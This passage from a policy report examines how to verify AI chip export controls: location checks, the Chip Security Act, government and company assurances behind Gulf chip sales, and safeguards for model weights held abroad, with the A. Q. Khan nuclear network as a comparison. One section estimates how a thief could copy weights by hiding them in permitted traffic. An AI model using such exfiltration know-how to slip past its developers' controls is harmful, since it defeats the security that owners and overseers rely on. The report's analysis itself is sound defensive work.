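| On-site inspection | Location | High | Invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Location | High | Not invasive |
| Video inspections and walkthroughs | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Export documents | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| Customer checks, and audits of those checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
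| Audits of computing power supplied to customers | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on judgement, not experiments, and some look generous. "High" is supposed to mean that a method is hard for all three kinds of opponent to evade, yet their paper uses the Supermicro indictment to show how someone can stage an on-site inspection. It also describes several ways to evade delay-based location checks. All three methods rated "high" test only location. They rated no method above "medium" for checking who uses the chips or what for, which are at issue in much of the Megaspeed affair.

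They recommend combining continuous location checks with inspections where something looks wrong. This suits BIS, which has few officers. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of reference servers. The higher annual figure is about 5 percent of BIS's current budget, although they would have the chip makers run the network.

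Practical testing has been limited. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. The prototype shows that a chip can respond when its owner cooperates, but not how the system performs when an owner tries to deceive it. A useful trial would give a skilled team some chips and a budget, and pay it for every false location the system accepted.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly be available first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. It is optional, so an honest data centre could use it to show where its chips are, but a smuggler would not switch it on. It would work as a general check only if sellers or governments required it. Nvidia would also hold the results, so BIS would again be relying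 on a company with an interest in what they show.

### The Chip Security Act

Interest in tracking chips extends beyond export-control specialists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding location features to chip software as a well-defined technical task, and enforcing the controls and reporting suspicious shipments to allies as much harder, open-ended problems. Congress has concentrated on the technical task. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 whose sponsors include Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat.

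The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Instead of location software, the department could choose facility inspections or company attestations (written statements, not the cryptographic kind), according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department chose written statements, the law would add little to what Company-1 allegedly gave Supermicro.

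In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the bill's use of the word "periodic" for audits, and wants them held at random or at very short notice so that owners cannot prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. "Periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them in its regulations. The one-year deadline is also a problem, because the requirement applies to chips as they are exported or transferred. As worded, it would not cover chips already in a foreign data centre unless they moved again.

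By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three in the final package. People familiar with the talks told her that the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

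### Objections from industry and host states

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes that they may be infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this, so the only source for the quotation is Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. The prototype and Nvidia's own product are better evidence that the basic idea works, though it is still untested against smugglers.

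Another objection is that customers will not trust chips that report to a foreign company or government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A partner government could have similar concerns about chips in the data centres that serve its hospitals or ministries. It might also fear that the US government would later use the reporting software to switch the chips off.

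Supporters can answer that the check needs very little information. The server sends a random number and the chip returns a signature, neither of which contains customer data, and a limit of 200 kilometres does not identify a building. This is a good answer about the measurement but a weaker one about the rest of the system, because the registry would list sites and owners, repeated checks would show when chips were running, and whoever controls software updates could add other functions. Independent experts could inspect the code, and the software could be limited to answering location requests. A host government could also run some of the reference servers, which would give it a share in the results, but BIS would then want its own servers for comparison.

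These methods reduce what BIS has to ask of a partner government, but it still has to ask for some things. Nvidia can probably rent space for a reference server in Singapore or Malaysia like any other customer, unless the government forbids it. BIS can make location checks and return requests a condition of a licence, but a host government can prohibit companies from complying, as China's commerce ministry did with US interviews in 2007. The registry needs records of resales between foreign companies, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would help to collect them.

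BIS most needs a partner government's consent when a check fails. If 500 chips registered in Johor stop responding, BIS can ask the owner for an explanation and refuse further exports, but it cannot inspect the racks without Malaysia's help.

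## The Gulf states: government assurances for chips and model weights

In the Gulf, the United States has tried to settle terms before the chips arrive, whereas in Malaysia BIS needs the government's help after something has gone wrong. The United States has relied partly on government assurances, which are formal promises by a host government about how people on its territory will hold, use and protect exported technology. But many of the promises behind the Gulf chip sales come from companies, and the US government has not published the conditions it attached to its first large approvals.

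### An "intergovernmental" agreement between two companies

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Microsoft (2024), a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern security and compliance. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

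The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists its subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Descriptions like this omit the terms an outsider would need to judge compliance, such as how soon G42 must report a security breach and whether Microsoft may inspect its sites. The most visible change was that G42 sold its investments in China and began removing Chinese hardware from its operations.

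Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (September 2024) reported that the companies were carrying out their commitments with "support and oversight" from both governments, but did not explain what the oversight involved. Microsoft is well placed to notice a breach because it works with G42 on their joint infrastructure, but its $1.5 billion investment in G42 gives it a reason to settle a problem quietly.

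### The most detailed promises on paper

BIS published a fuller set of requirements in October 2024, when it created the Data Center Validated End User programme. A data centre that passes a US review can receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Under the Federal Register (2024) terms, an applicant must list its current and potential customers unless a law forbids it, describe its security, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Once approved, it must report to BIS twice a year and may not transfer the chips to another company in the same country without separate permission. Malaysia's own chip rules did not cover such domestic transfers.

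The applicant's government also has to approach the US Commerce and State departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. BIS skipped this step in China in 2007, and Beijing then held up reviews for more than 18 months. In its announcement, BIS said only that the programme "may include" assurances from the host government, which is less definite than the rule.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration expanded the programme through the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to limit how much AI computing power most countries could buy. Under the text reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a country outside a group of close US allies could receive chips with up to 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government could get up to double that limit by giving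 assurances. An approved company could separately build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027.

In return, the data centre had to make promises that BIS could check to varying degrees:

| What the data centre promised | What BIS would have to go on |
|---|---|
| To account for every chip, including lost and broken ones | A report on each site, twice a year |
| To meet the security standard for sensitive US government cloud systems | A yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor |
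| To end its dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced network equipment | A supply-chain plan |
| To disclose Chinese shareholders, lenders and joint ventures | The company's own reports |
| To keep the chips in the approved country | Evidence such as reply times to nearby secure servers |
| To vet staff and watch for insiders | A vetting plan and an insider-threat programme |

Apart from its own audits of records and buildings, BIS would have only the assessor's certificate and the reply times as evidence that did not rest mainly on the company's word. A company that broke the terms could lose its approved status, in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further chips. A company that had done nothing wrong could also lose that status if either government withdrew from the arrangement between them.

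BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so no Gulf company had to meet its terms under that rule. It remains the most detailed public account of what the United States thought a trustworthy foreign data centre operator should promise.

### 35,000 chips each

The Trump administration replaced the plan with separate deals. It announced an AI partnership with the UAE during the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and later announced one with Saudi Arabia. The UAE Embassy describes the Emirati deal as a framework between governments that aligns their regulatory standards and security protocols. The deal's main project is a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies.

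On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the first large sales, allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests the details were still unsettled when the department announced the sales.

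The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has called on the department to publish these "vague" requirements. Keeping some of them secret is defensible, because a description of guard patrols and network defences would help an attacker. But the department could safely publish the basic terms, such as how often G42 must count its chips, which customers it must refuse and what happens if it fails to comply. Until the department does so, outsiders who learn that G42 has rented chips to a particular customer cannot tell whether it broke a condition.

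Besides giving assurances, G42 is testing a system called the Common Operating Picture, which the UAE Embassy says will give US partners a real-time view of the American AI chips in the UAE. The system is supposed to track every workload cryptographically and confirm that only authorized customers use the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it as "a voluntary framework".

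If it works as described, US officials would see which account ran which job as it happened, instead of waiting six months for a report. This would help show how the chips are used, on which BIS has little evidence in the Megaspeed case. But linking a job to an account cryptographically doesn't necessarily reveal who is behind the account. G42 also runs the system and decides which machines to connect to it. US officials could test the system by comparing its list of chips with Nvidia's delivery records. They could also, with G42's agreement in advance, try to rent computing power through a shell company with a Chinese parent and see whether anyone notices.

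### Licence-free until April 2027

In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE far wider access to advanced AI chips. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42, its cloud business Core42 and the UAE's government agencies can receive these chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can also receive them in the UAE without one. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

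The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, whereas the 2025 approval gave inspectors a total to compare with the machines in the building. At about 2.3 kilowatts a chip, the ratio in Humain's latest building plans, 35,000 chips would need 82 megawatts, a twelfth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. G42 can now buy chips for the rest of that capacity without asking BIS to approve each purchase, so BIS will need sales records from Nvidia and the server builders to know how many chips should be there. The rule's public table also gives no address for G42 or Humain.

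The rule also doesn't set out security or reporting conditions for G42, although it describes the new access as consistent with the 2025 framework. Conditions from that framework or the earlier approval may still apply. BIS kept its restrictions on forbidden users and uses. In November 2026, it added a limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. That limit also covers the UAE, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

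G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. The companies might only have to incorporate in an American state, or they might have to sell a majority stake to an American owner. BIS did not answer the publication's questions. G42 said it already had substantial US ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

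These possibilities would affect verification very differently. If G42 were incorporated in Delaware, US courts could more easily order it to hand over records, but the same people could still own it and work in its server halls. An American majority owner could replace the managers and send in its own auditors. Even then, BIS would be relying on the seller or owner to be honest, and prosecutors say people inside Supermicro were dishonest.

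The table shows who checks each arrangement and what the public texts give as the consequence of a breach.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Published consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | The companies, with oversight by both governments | None |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | BIS | None |
| G42's tracking system | G42 runs it and US partners can view it | None, because it is voluntary |
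| Licence-free status for G42 and Core42, 2026 | BIS, which has an export control officer in the UAE | None specific to the two companies, but their status expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it |

Even if no penalty for a breach has been published, BIS can respond, for instance by refusing licences or putting a company on the Entity List. But a published penalty would make it harder for Washington to ignore a breach for diplomatic reasons.

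### Whether a Gulf government would keep its word

A host government has enforcement powers on its territory that no American company or official has. The UAE can send police into a G42 building, order staff to answer questions and prosecute anyone who moves a server without permission. Its promise therefore gives BIS grounds to ask it to use those powers.

It also has a lot to lose. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) points out that Nvidia has no equal as a supplier of chips for training AI models, and that AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals to export their chips. A country that has built a one-gigawatt site for American chips would be left with half-empty buildings if the supply stopped.

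How strongly this deters cheating depends on Washington as well as on the host. Suppose *G* is what the host gains by allowing a diversion, *V* is the value of its future supplies, *p* is the chance that Washington finds out, and *q* is the chance that it then cuts off those supplies. On these terms alone, the host does better by keeping its promise if:

*p* × *q* × *V* > *G*

If Washington would discover one diversion in five and act on half of those, future supplies would have to be worth ten times the gain from diversion to deter it. Inspections raise *p*, the chance of discovery. Other American interests in the country can lower *q*, the chance that Washington acts on what it discovers. In the UAE these interests are large, and include US military bases and an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The July 2026 rule cites both the UAE's commitment to effective export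 controls and its help to the United States against Iran. That help is not evidence of where the chips are, and it gives Washington a reason to overlook a problem with them.

The host government may also be investigating a company it owns. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, chairs the company, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain broke a condition, a Saudi official would have to report a company chaired by his own prime minister to Washington. BIS would be relying on evidence from a government that had profited from the violation as an owner and failed to prevent it as a regulator. Malaysia's government had an interest in its data-centre industry, but it did not own Speedmatrix.

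An assurance still has some value when the government giving it owns the company. Such a government can usually see the company's books and replace its managers, so it will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about a breach. This makes it easier for Washington to assign blame once a breach is known, but does not make the government more likely to disclose one.

G42 sells "sovereign AI", which it pitches as a way for governments to run AI on its machines while keeping legal control over their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming an American company would "fatally compromise" this pitch, because US law would then reach the data. The tracking system raises a milder version of the same problem, because it shows US officials every job. Customers who want to keep their work from Washington may object to that even if they are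 doing nothing wrong.

The newest Gulf deal relies more on American ownership. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres there, and the rest to the state-owned company QAI, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). BIS can demand records from the American owners directly, but its officers will still need Qatar's consent to enter the buildings.

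### The public evidence so far

Before 2025, the US government had blocked large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. The public evidence that the new arrangements prevent this comes mostly from interested parties. Microsoft reports that it and G42 are following their agreement. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived. Helberg has praised G42's tracking system, and BIS says it works closely with Emirati authorities. None of these statements includes a count of chips, an outside audit or the result of an end-use check.

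They do not describe a diversion either, but they would be unlikely to even if one had occurred. Chips that arrived in spring 2026 have also had little time to go missing. June Park, a political economist, expects the uncertainty over G42's status to last as long as Washington "sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". That lack of evidence is hard to interpret because BIS has not said how often its officers have counted chips at G42 or Humain.

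Humain plans to install about 6,000 more Nvidia chips from the last quarter of 2026, and another 21,000 from mid-2027. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to end-use checks. Counting the chips now, while the sites are fairly small, would give later inspectors a baseline.

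War has made it harder to account for chips. In March 2026, attacks damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. If a strike destroyed a hall of AI servers, the owner could legitimately report thousands of chips lost, but it could also include a few hundred that it had already sold. The host government would control access to the wreckage. BIS would need someone to collect serial numbers there, or at least records sent abroad before the attack showing which chips were running in the hall.

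### Protecting weights that somebody else's building holds

Counting cannot detect the theft of model weights, because the originals stay in place when someone copies them. The developer has to monitor the routes by which someone could take a copy, and later look for signs that a stolen copy is in use.

An American developer might run its best model in a data centre owned by G42. If the weights fill one terabyte (roughly a trillion parameters at one byte each), a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second.

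Access logs record which account or machine opened the model weight files, and when. The developer should have each entry sent to its own servers immediately, since an on-site administrator could edit a log stored locally. The logs might then show that an engineer read a whole file at three in the morning, even though the on-site servers load it only at start-up. They would not record someone removing a disk and copying it elsewhere.

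Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk. The developer sends the weights to Abu Dhabi encrypted and keeps the key on a server in the United States. When a chip in Abu Dhabi starts up, the server checks it by remote attestation and releases the key only if the chip is approved and running approved software. The software then decrypts the weights inside protected memory. If G42 moved the chip or changed the software, the developer could refuse the next request for the key.

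This lets the developer largely enforce the host's promise itself, but it has limits. Refusing the next request does not erase a key that a running machine already holds. The approved software may have a flaw that lets an operator read the weights. The host also has the hardware, so a well-equipped state could take a chip to a laboratory and try to defeat the protected memory.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines told operators to work out how much output each connection needed for its proper purpose and to block anything above that. If the weights could still leak out within six months at the permitted rate, the connection had to be a narrow one, such as a service that accepts questions and returns answers. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a one-terabyte model the dividing line is:

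1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes per token (the word fragments that models produce), that is roughly 16,000 tokens a second. A busy commercial service would exceed this, so its main connection would have to be narrow.

A limit on outgoing data slows a patient thief but doesn't stop him. Suppose the service sends out 10 million bytes a second and the thief hides pieces of the weights in 1 percent of that traffic. He could copy the whole model in 116 days without exceeding the limit. If there were no limit, he could do it in 13 minutes, leaving the developer far less time to notice. The limit covers only network connections, so the site also needs guards to stop people from carrying out disks.

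### Recognizing a stolen model

If a copy of the weights leaks, the developer may be able to recognize it. When a rival publishes its weights, the developer can compare them directly with its own. A copy that has been trained a little further will usually still have weights close to the original's, while two models trained separately will not.

More often, the developer can only ask the rival model questions. It can prepare by teaching its own model secret answers to nonsense questions. Suppose it plants 20 such answers, each a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000. An unrelated model restricted to the same list would have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting any given answer right, and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting three or more of the 20 right.

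Ordinary resemblance between two models is much weaker evidence of theft. A rival can train its model on millions of answers from the developer's public service, which is called distillation, and the resulting model can have the same style and make some of the same mistakes. Distillation may break the developer's terms of use, but it does not show that anyone took the weights. Secret answers help to distinguish distillation from theft, provided the rival never happened to ask those questions. But further training can erase the secret answers, so a failed test does not clear the rival.

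A match also would not show which data centre the copy came from. The developer could solve this by planting different answers in the version it sends to each country. If the rival's model gave the Abu Dhabi answers, investigators would start in Abu Dhabi. But the test requires access to the rival's model, and a military or intelligence service that stole weights could use them on its own computers for years without letting outsiders query them.

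### What the developer would need the host to tell it

The developer may find that an employee's account copied a file, but it cannot easily find out whether a foreign intelligence service paid the employee, threatened his family or stole his password. The local police can examine his bank, travel and phone records. Background checks can also depend on governments. A data centre in Abu Dhabi may have to rely on what Emirati or other foreign authorities will tell it about whether a technician once worked for the Chinese military.

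State compulsion is even harder to detect. An Emirati security agency might order a data-centre manager to let its technicians in for a night and forbid him to mention it. An American auditor who arrived a month later could find every server in place and every log in order. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines required data centres to have procedures against the seizure of chips, but these are of little use when a local manager's own government demands access.

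A government's assurance that it will not order anyone to hand over model weights is necessary, because no one else can make that promise. It is also weak, because only the government and the people it silenced would know if it broke the promise. A developer can reduce the damage by controlling the encryption keys from abroad and staffing the site with its own people, though staff on Emirati territory are also subject to Emirati orders. It can rule out the risk at that site only by keeping its most valuable weights elsewhere.

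### The US control on weights that never took effect

The Diffusion Rule would have left less of this to developers. It created a worldwide licence requirement for the unpublished weights of advanced models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training (also described in a summary on JD Supra). About 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take 100 days to perform that many. The threshold would have risen as the best openly published models improved, so that companies would not need licences for models no better than those anyone could download.

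BIS would normally have refused a licence to send controlled weights to a company with headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries and territories, which included neither Gulf state. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the partners could store their weights in most other countries if they owned or operated the facility and met the guidelines on security and staff. BIS would therefore probably have refused a licence to send G42 a copy of an American model, but an American company could have run the same model in a building that G42 owned if the American company operated the facility.

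Under the rule, the US also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips. This mattered for the Gulf because G42's 35,000 approved chips are much faster than H100s and could train a model above the threshold in less than 100 days.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that, shortly before that date, the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply in the meantime, since BIS might have enforced the rule later.

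Now that the specific control is gone, weights appear to fall under the general export rules. These rules can still require a licence to send unpublished technology to a company on the Entity List, to an embargoed country or for certain weapons and military-intelligence uses. They do not require a developer to encrypt its weights, limit outgoing data or tell BIS which countries hold a copy. The unpublished conditions on the Gulf chip sales may include some of these duties. Any they leave out would have to come from the developer's own security policy and its contract with the data centre.

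### Where developers are placing their models

American developers have committed to large sites in the Gulf. OpenAI is helping to develop Stargate UAE. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI and xAI are among the eight companies that can bring chips into the UAE without a licence.

These announcements concern buildings, power and chips, and do not commit either company to placing its best models there. A developer could use a Gulf site for smaller models and send harder questions to models in the United States, which would add a short delay. But to run any model on chips in Abu Dhabi, it has to load the weights onto those chips, so serving customers from a Gulf site means putting the weights of the model they use in the building.

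Humain has also reserved 50 megawatts of its planned capacity for an unnamed American customer. Installation should start in June 2027, but the companies have yet to sign final agreements. The customer can still insist on holding the encryption keys outside Saudi Arabia and receiving the access logs directly. It will have less bargaining power once it depends on the site.

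## The Khan network: a Malaysian police report and Pakistan's written answers

In the AI chip cases, nobody outside the companies has published a count of what the suspected buyers received. Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear supply network is easier to judge because one of its customers gave up its weapons programme and let inspectors examine the goods. The inspectors could then compare their findings with what governments along the supply route had told them.

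Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, and from the 1980s he sold the same technology abroad. His main product was the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. Operators can then draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Thousands of linked centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if the gas passes through more of them, material for a bomb.

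On 4 October 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with the logo of a Malaysian factory. On 19 December, Libya announced that it was abandoning its secret programme. It asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep their nuclear commitments, to check what it had done. The IAEA reported the results in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004) and in two later reports with almost the same title, from August 2004 and September 2008.

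Much of the remaining evidence was in three other countries. Malaysia had the factory and the middleman who had placed the order, Pakistan had Khan, and Switzerland had the files of a family of engineers who had worked for him.

### What Malaysia's police disclosed

On 10 November 2003, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 asked the intelligence branch of Malaysia's police for help. They named Khan and B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, as well as the factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (Scope). The police published their findings three months later in the *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004).

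Tahir told the police that he had gone with Khan to meet Libyan officials in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai from 1997. In 2001 Tahir offered Scope, a factory with about 30 permanent staff, what he described as an order for the oil and gas industry. On his recommendation, Scope hired a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, who set up the machines. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. Between December 2002 and August 2003 it sent the finished parts to Dubai in four shipments, worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time).

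The police also listed the parts found on the ship, which came to 25,442 pieces of nine kinds, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 pumps and 2,208 "crash rings". The identical totals are what one would expect if the parts were for 2,208 centrifuges that each needed one of each. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, so that many would be a little over a fifth of the order.

Even so, the police concluded that Scope's managers had not known what they were making. Tahir and Tinner had not told them, and the aluminium was not a controlled item. According to the staff, Tinner took back his drawings after each job and erased them from the factory's computers. When he left in October 2003, he took his hard disk and his personnel file. The police also showed photographs of the seized parts to experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute, who could not say for certain that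 the parts came from a centrifuge.

The experts' opinion supports the company less than it appears to, because they saw pictures of separate parts and said they would need to see much more of the assembly. Scope's engineers, by contrast, had worked from the drawings for months and knew how many of each part the customer wanted. Tinner's behaviour is better evidence for the company, since he would have had little need to hide the drawings from people who already knew the secret. But he may have been hiding them from the workforce, or from any police who came later, rather than from the managers.

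The police were also investigating a company linked to the prime minister's family. The Washington Times (2004) reported that his son controlled Scope. The prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, was briefed on the case on 13 November and ordered the police to investigate thoroughly. The published findings do not mention the family connection. An opposition leader, Lim Kit Siang, called for an all-party inquiry so that people could trust the decision to clear the company. Dawn's *N-trading* reported that John Bolton, a senior US official, appeared to accept Scope's explanation, but he did not say what he based this on.

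At this stage only the Malaysian police could question Tahir. Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004) reported that the day after they published his account, the foreign minister would not say what would happen to him. According to the Mail & Guardian, Malaysia detained him in May 2004 as a threat to national security, under a law that allowed detention without trial. He therefore never had to repeat his account under cross-examination. The IAEA later interviewed members of the network, but its reports on Libya do not name them.

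### How Tahir's account held up

The inspectors in Libya were able to check several of Tahir's claims.

| What the police reported from Tahir | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|
| Middlemen drew on suppliers in several countries | Companies or individuals in 13 countries, including Malaysia, had made or shipped equipment |
| The network equipped a workshop in Libya called "Machine Shop 1001" | The workshop existed, under that name, at Janzour |
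| Libya first approached Khan in 1997 | A Libyan official had met him in January 1984, and another did so between 1989 and 1991 |
| Centrifuges went to Libya by air from Pakistan in 2001 or 2002 | Twenty complete centrifuges of an older type arrived in 1997 and two of a newer type in September 2000 |
| Enriched uranium went to Libya by air from Pakistan in about 2001 | A large cylinder of uranium gas arrived in February 2001, but it was natural uranium and its origin is unknown |

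Tahir was most reliable about business he had taken part in. He said he had begun working with Khan in 1994 or 1995, so he had not been at the earlier meetings with Libya. His account of the flights repeated what Khan had told him. The mistake about enrichment may not be his. The police text has "enriched uranium" in brackets after UF6, the formula for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Whoever added the brackets may not have known that the gas can contain uranium at any level of enrichment.

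The claim about the uranium changed again when the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, wrote that the Malaysian police had attributed it to US and British intelligence officials. The police had in fact attributed it to Tahir, who had heard it from Khan. A reader of both accounts could have concluded that Western intelligence had confirmed Tahir's story, when he was its only source.

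The police findings also have inconsistencies and gaps. The police gave the number of component types Scope made as 14 in one place and 12 in another. They counted four shipments, all sent to one Dubai trading company and none earlier than December 2002. But they attached a delivery note dated 1 August 2002, addressed to a different company in Dubai and redirected to a third on Tinner's instructions, and did not explain whether this was a fifth shipment. The date matters because, according to the IAEA, parts for the newer centrifuges were already reaching Libya in large quantities in December 2002, when the first of the four shipments was just leaving for Dubai. Either Scope had sent some parts earlier, or the first parts came from other factories.

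Finally, the police suggested treating the seizure itself with "scepticism". Tahir had told them that the BBC China was carrying another consignment for Libya and that nobody had stopped it. The seizure was certainly incomplete, because a container of centrifuge parts that the authorities had missed on the same ship reached Libya in March 2004. That container does not confirm Tahir's story, since he described castings and a dynamo for the workshop, and it does not make the seized parts any less genuine.

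### Libya's disclosures as a cross-check

Libya itself reported that container to the IAEA. The governments that had seized the ship did not know they had missed any parts, so Libya could have hidden them at little risk. Its disclosure is therefore good evidence that it meant to cooperate.

In December 2003, Libya gave the IAEA a four-page timeline that left out its meetings with Khan before 1995. Although Libya had given inspectors access to every site they asked to see and had little left to protect, the IAEA learned of these meetings only in early 2007, and only because it could question members of the network outside the country. Libya supplied the details when asked. It had few documents from those years and said that records had been lost in repeated reorganizations.

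The statements that were easiest to verify concerned things still in Libya. The government said it had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate. The producers' documents confirmed the total, and inspectors counted 6,367 drums, as Libya had declared. They then chose 160 drums at random and measured the contents. If 2 percent of the drums had held something else, this sample would have had about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula that applies to missing chips.

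The IAEA needed help from outside Libya on the centrifuges because nearly all the equipment was foreign. It compared Libya's statements with the parts, samples wiped from their surfaces, and shipping papers. Libya also gave it details of payments to the network. The agency traced engineers who in 1986 had designed nuclear facilities that another intermediary sold to Libya. The engineers knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but nobody had told them who the client was.

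In its 2008 report, the agency called a Libyan statement "consistent" if it agreed with everything else the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little information to confirm it but nothing credible to contradict it. The table uses these grades for the main findings and also lists two claims on which the Libya reports contain no conclusion.

| Finding | Where the evidence came from | IAEA's grading |
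|---|---|---|
| Libya ordered 10,000 newer centrifuges and received many parts for them, but no rotors | Libya, network members, payment and shipping records, inspections and samples | Consistent |
| Traces of enriched uranium in Libya came from imported equipment | Libya, Pakistan, and the IAEA's own analysis | Consistent |
| Libya's first centrifuge deal with Khan, in 1991, brought it no complete machines | Libya, network members, shipping records, and Iranian scientists who saw some of the goods | Not inconsistent |
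| Libya received only about 2 of the 20 tonnes of uranium gas it had discussed buying | Libya and network members | Not inconsistent |
| Libya did nothing with the weapon designs it received | Libya, and visits to its institutes and workshops | Not inconsistent |
| Scope's managers did not know what they were making | Malaysian police | None |
| Khan acted without his government's authority | Pakistan, and a confession that Khan later withdrew | None |

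The two findings rated "consistent" are the ones for which inspectors could examine the equipment and take their own samples. Interviews with members of the network added less, because several had taken part in the same deals and all had reasons to play down their own role. The number of sources does not explain the grades. Four kinds of evidence support the finding about the 1991 deal, but most of the Libyan paperwork was gone and much of the equipment had never reached Libya.

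### Pakistan's answers on Khan's behalf

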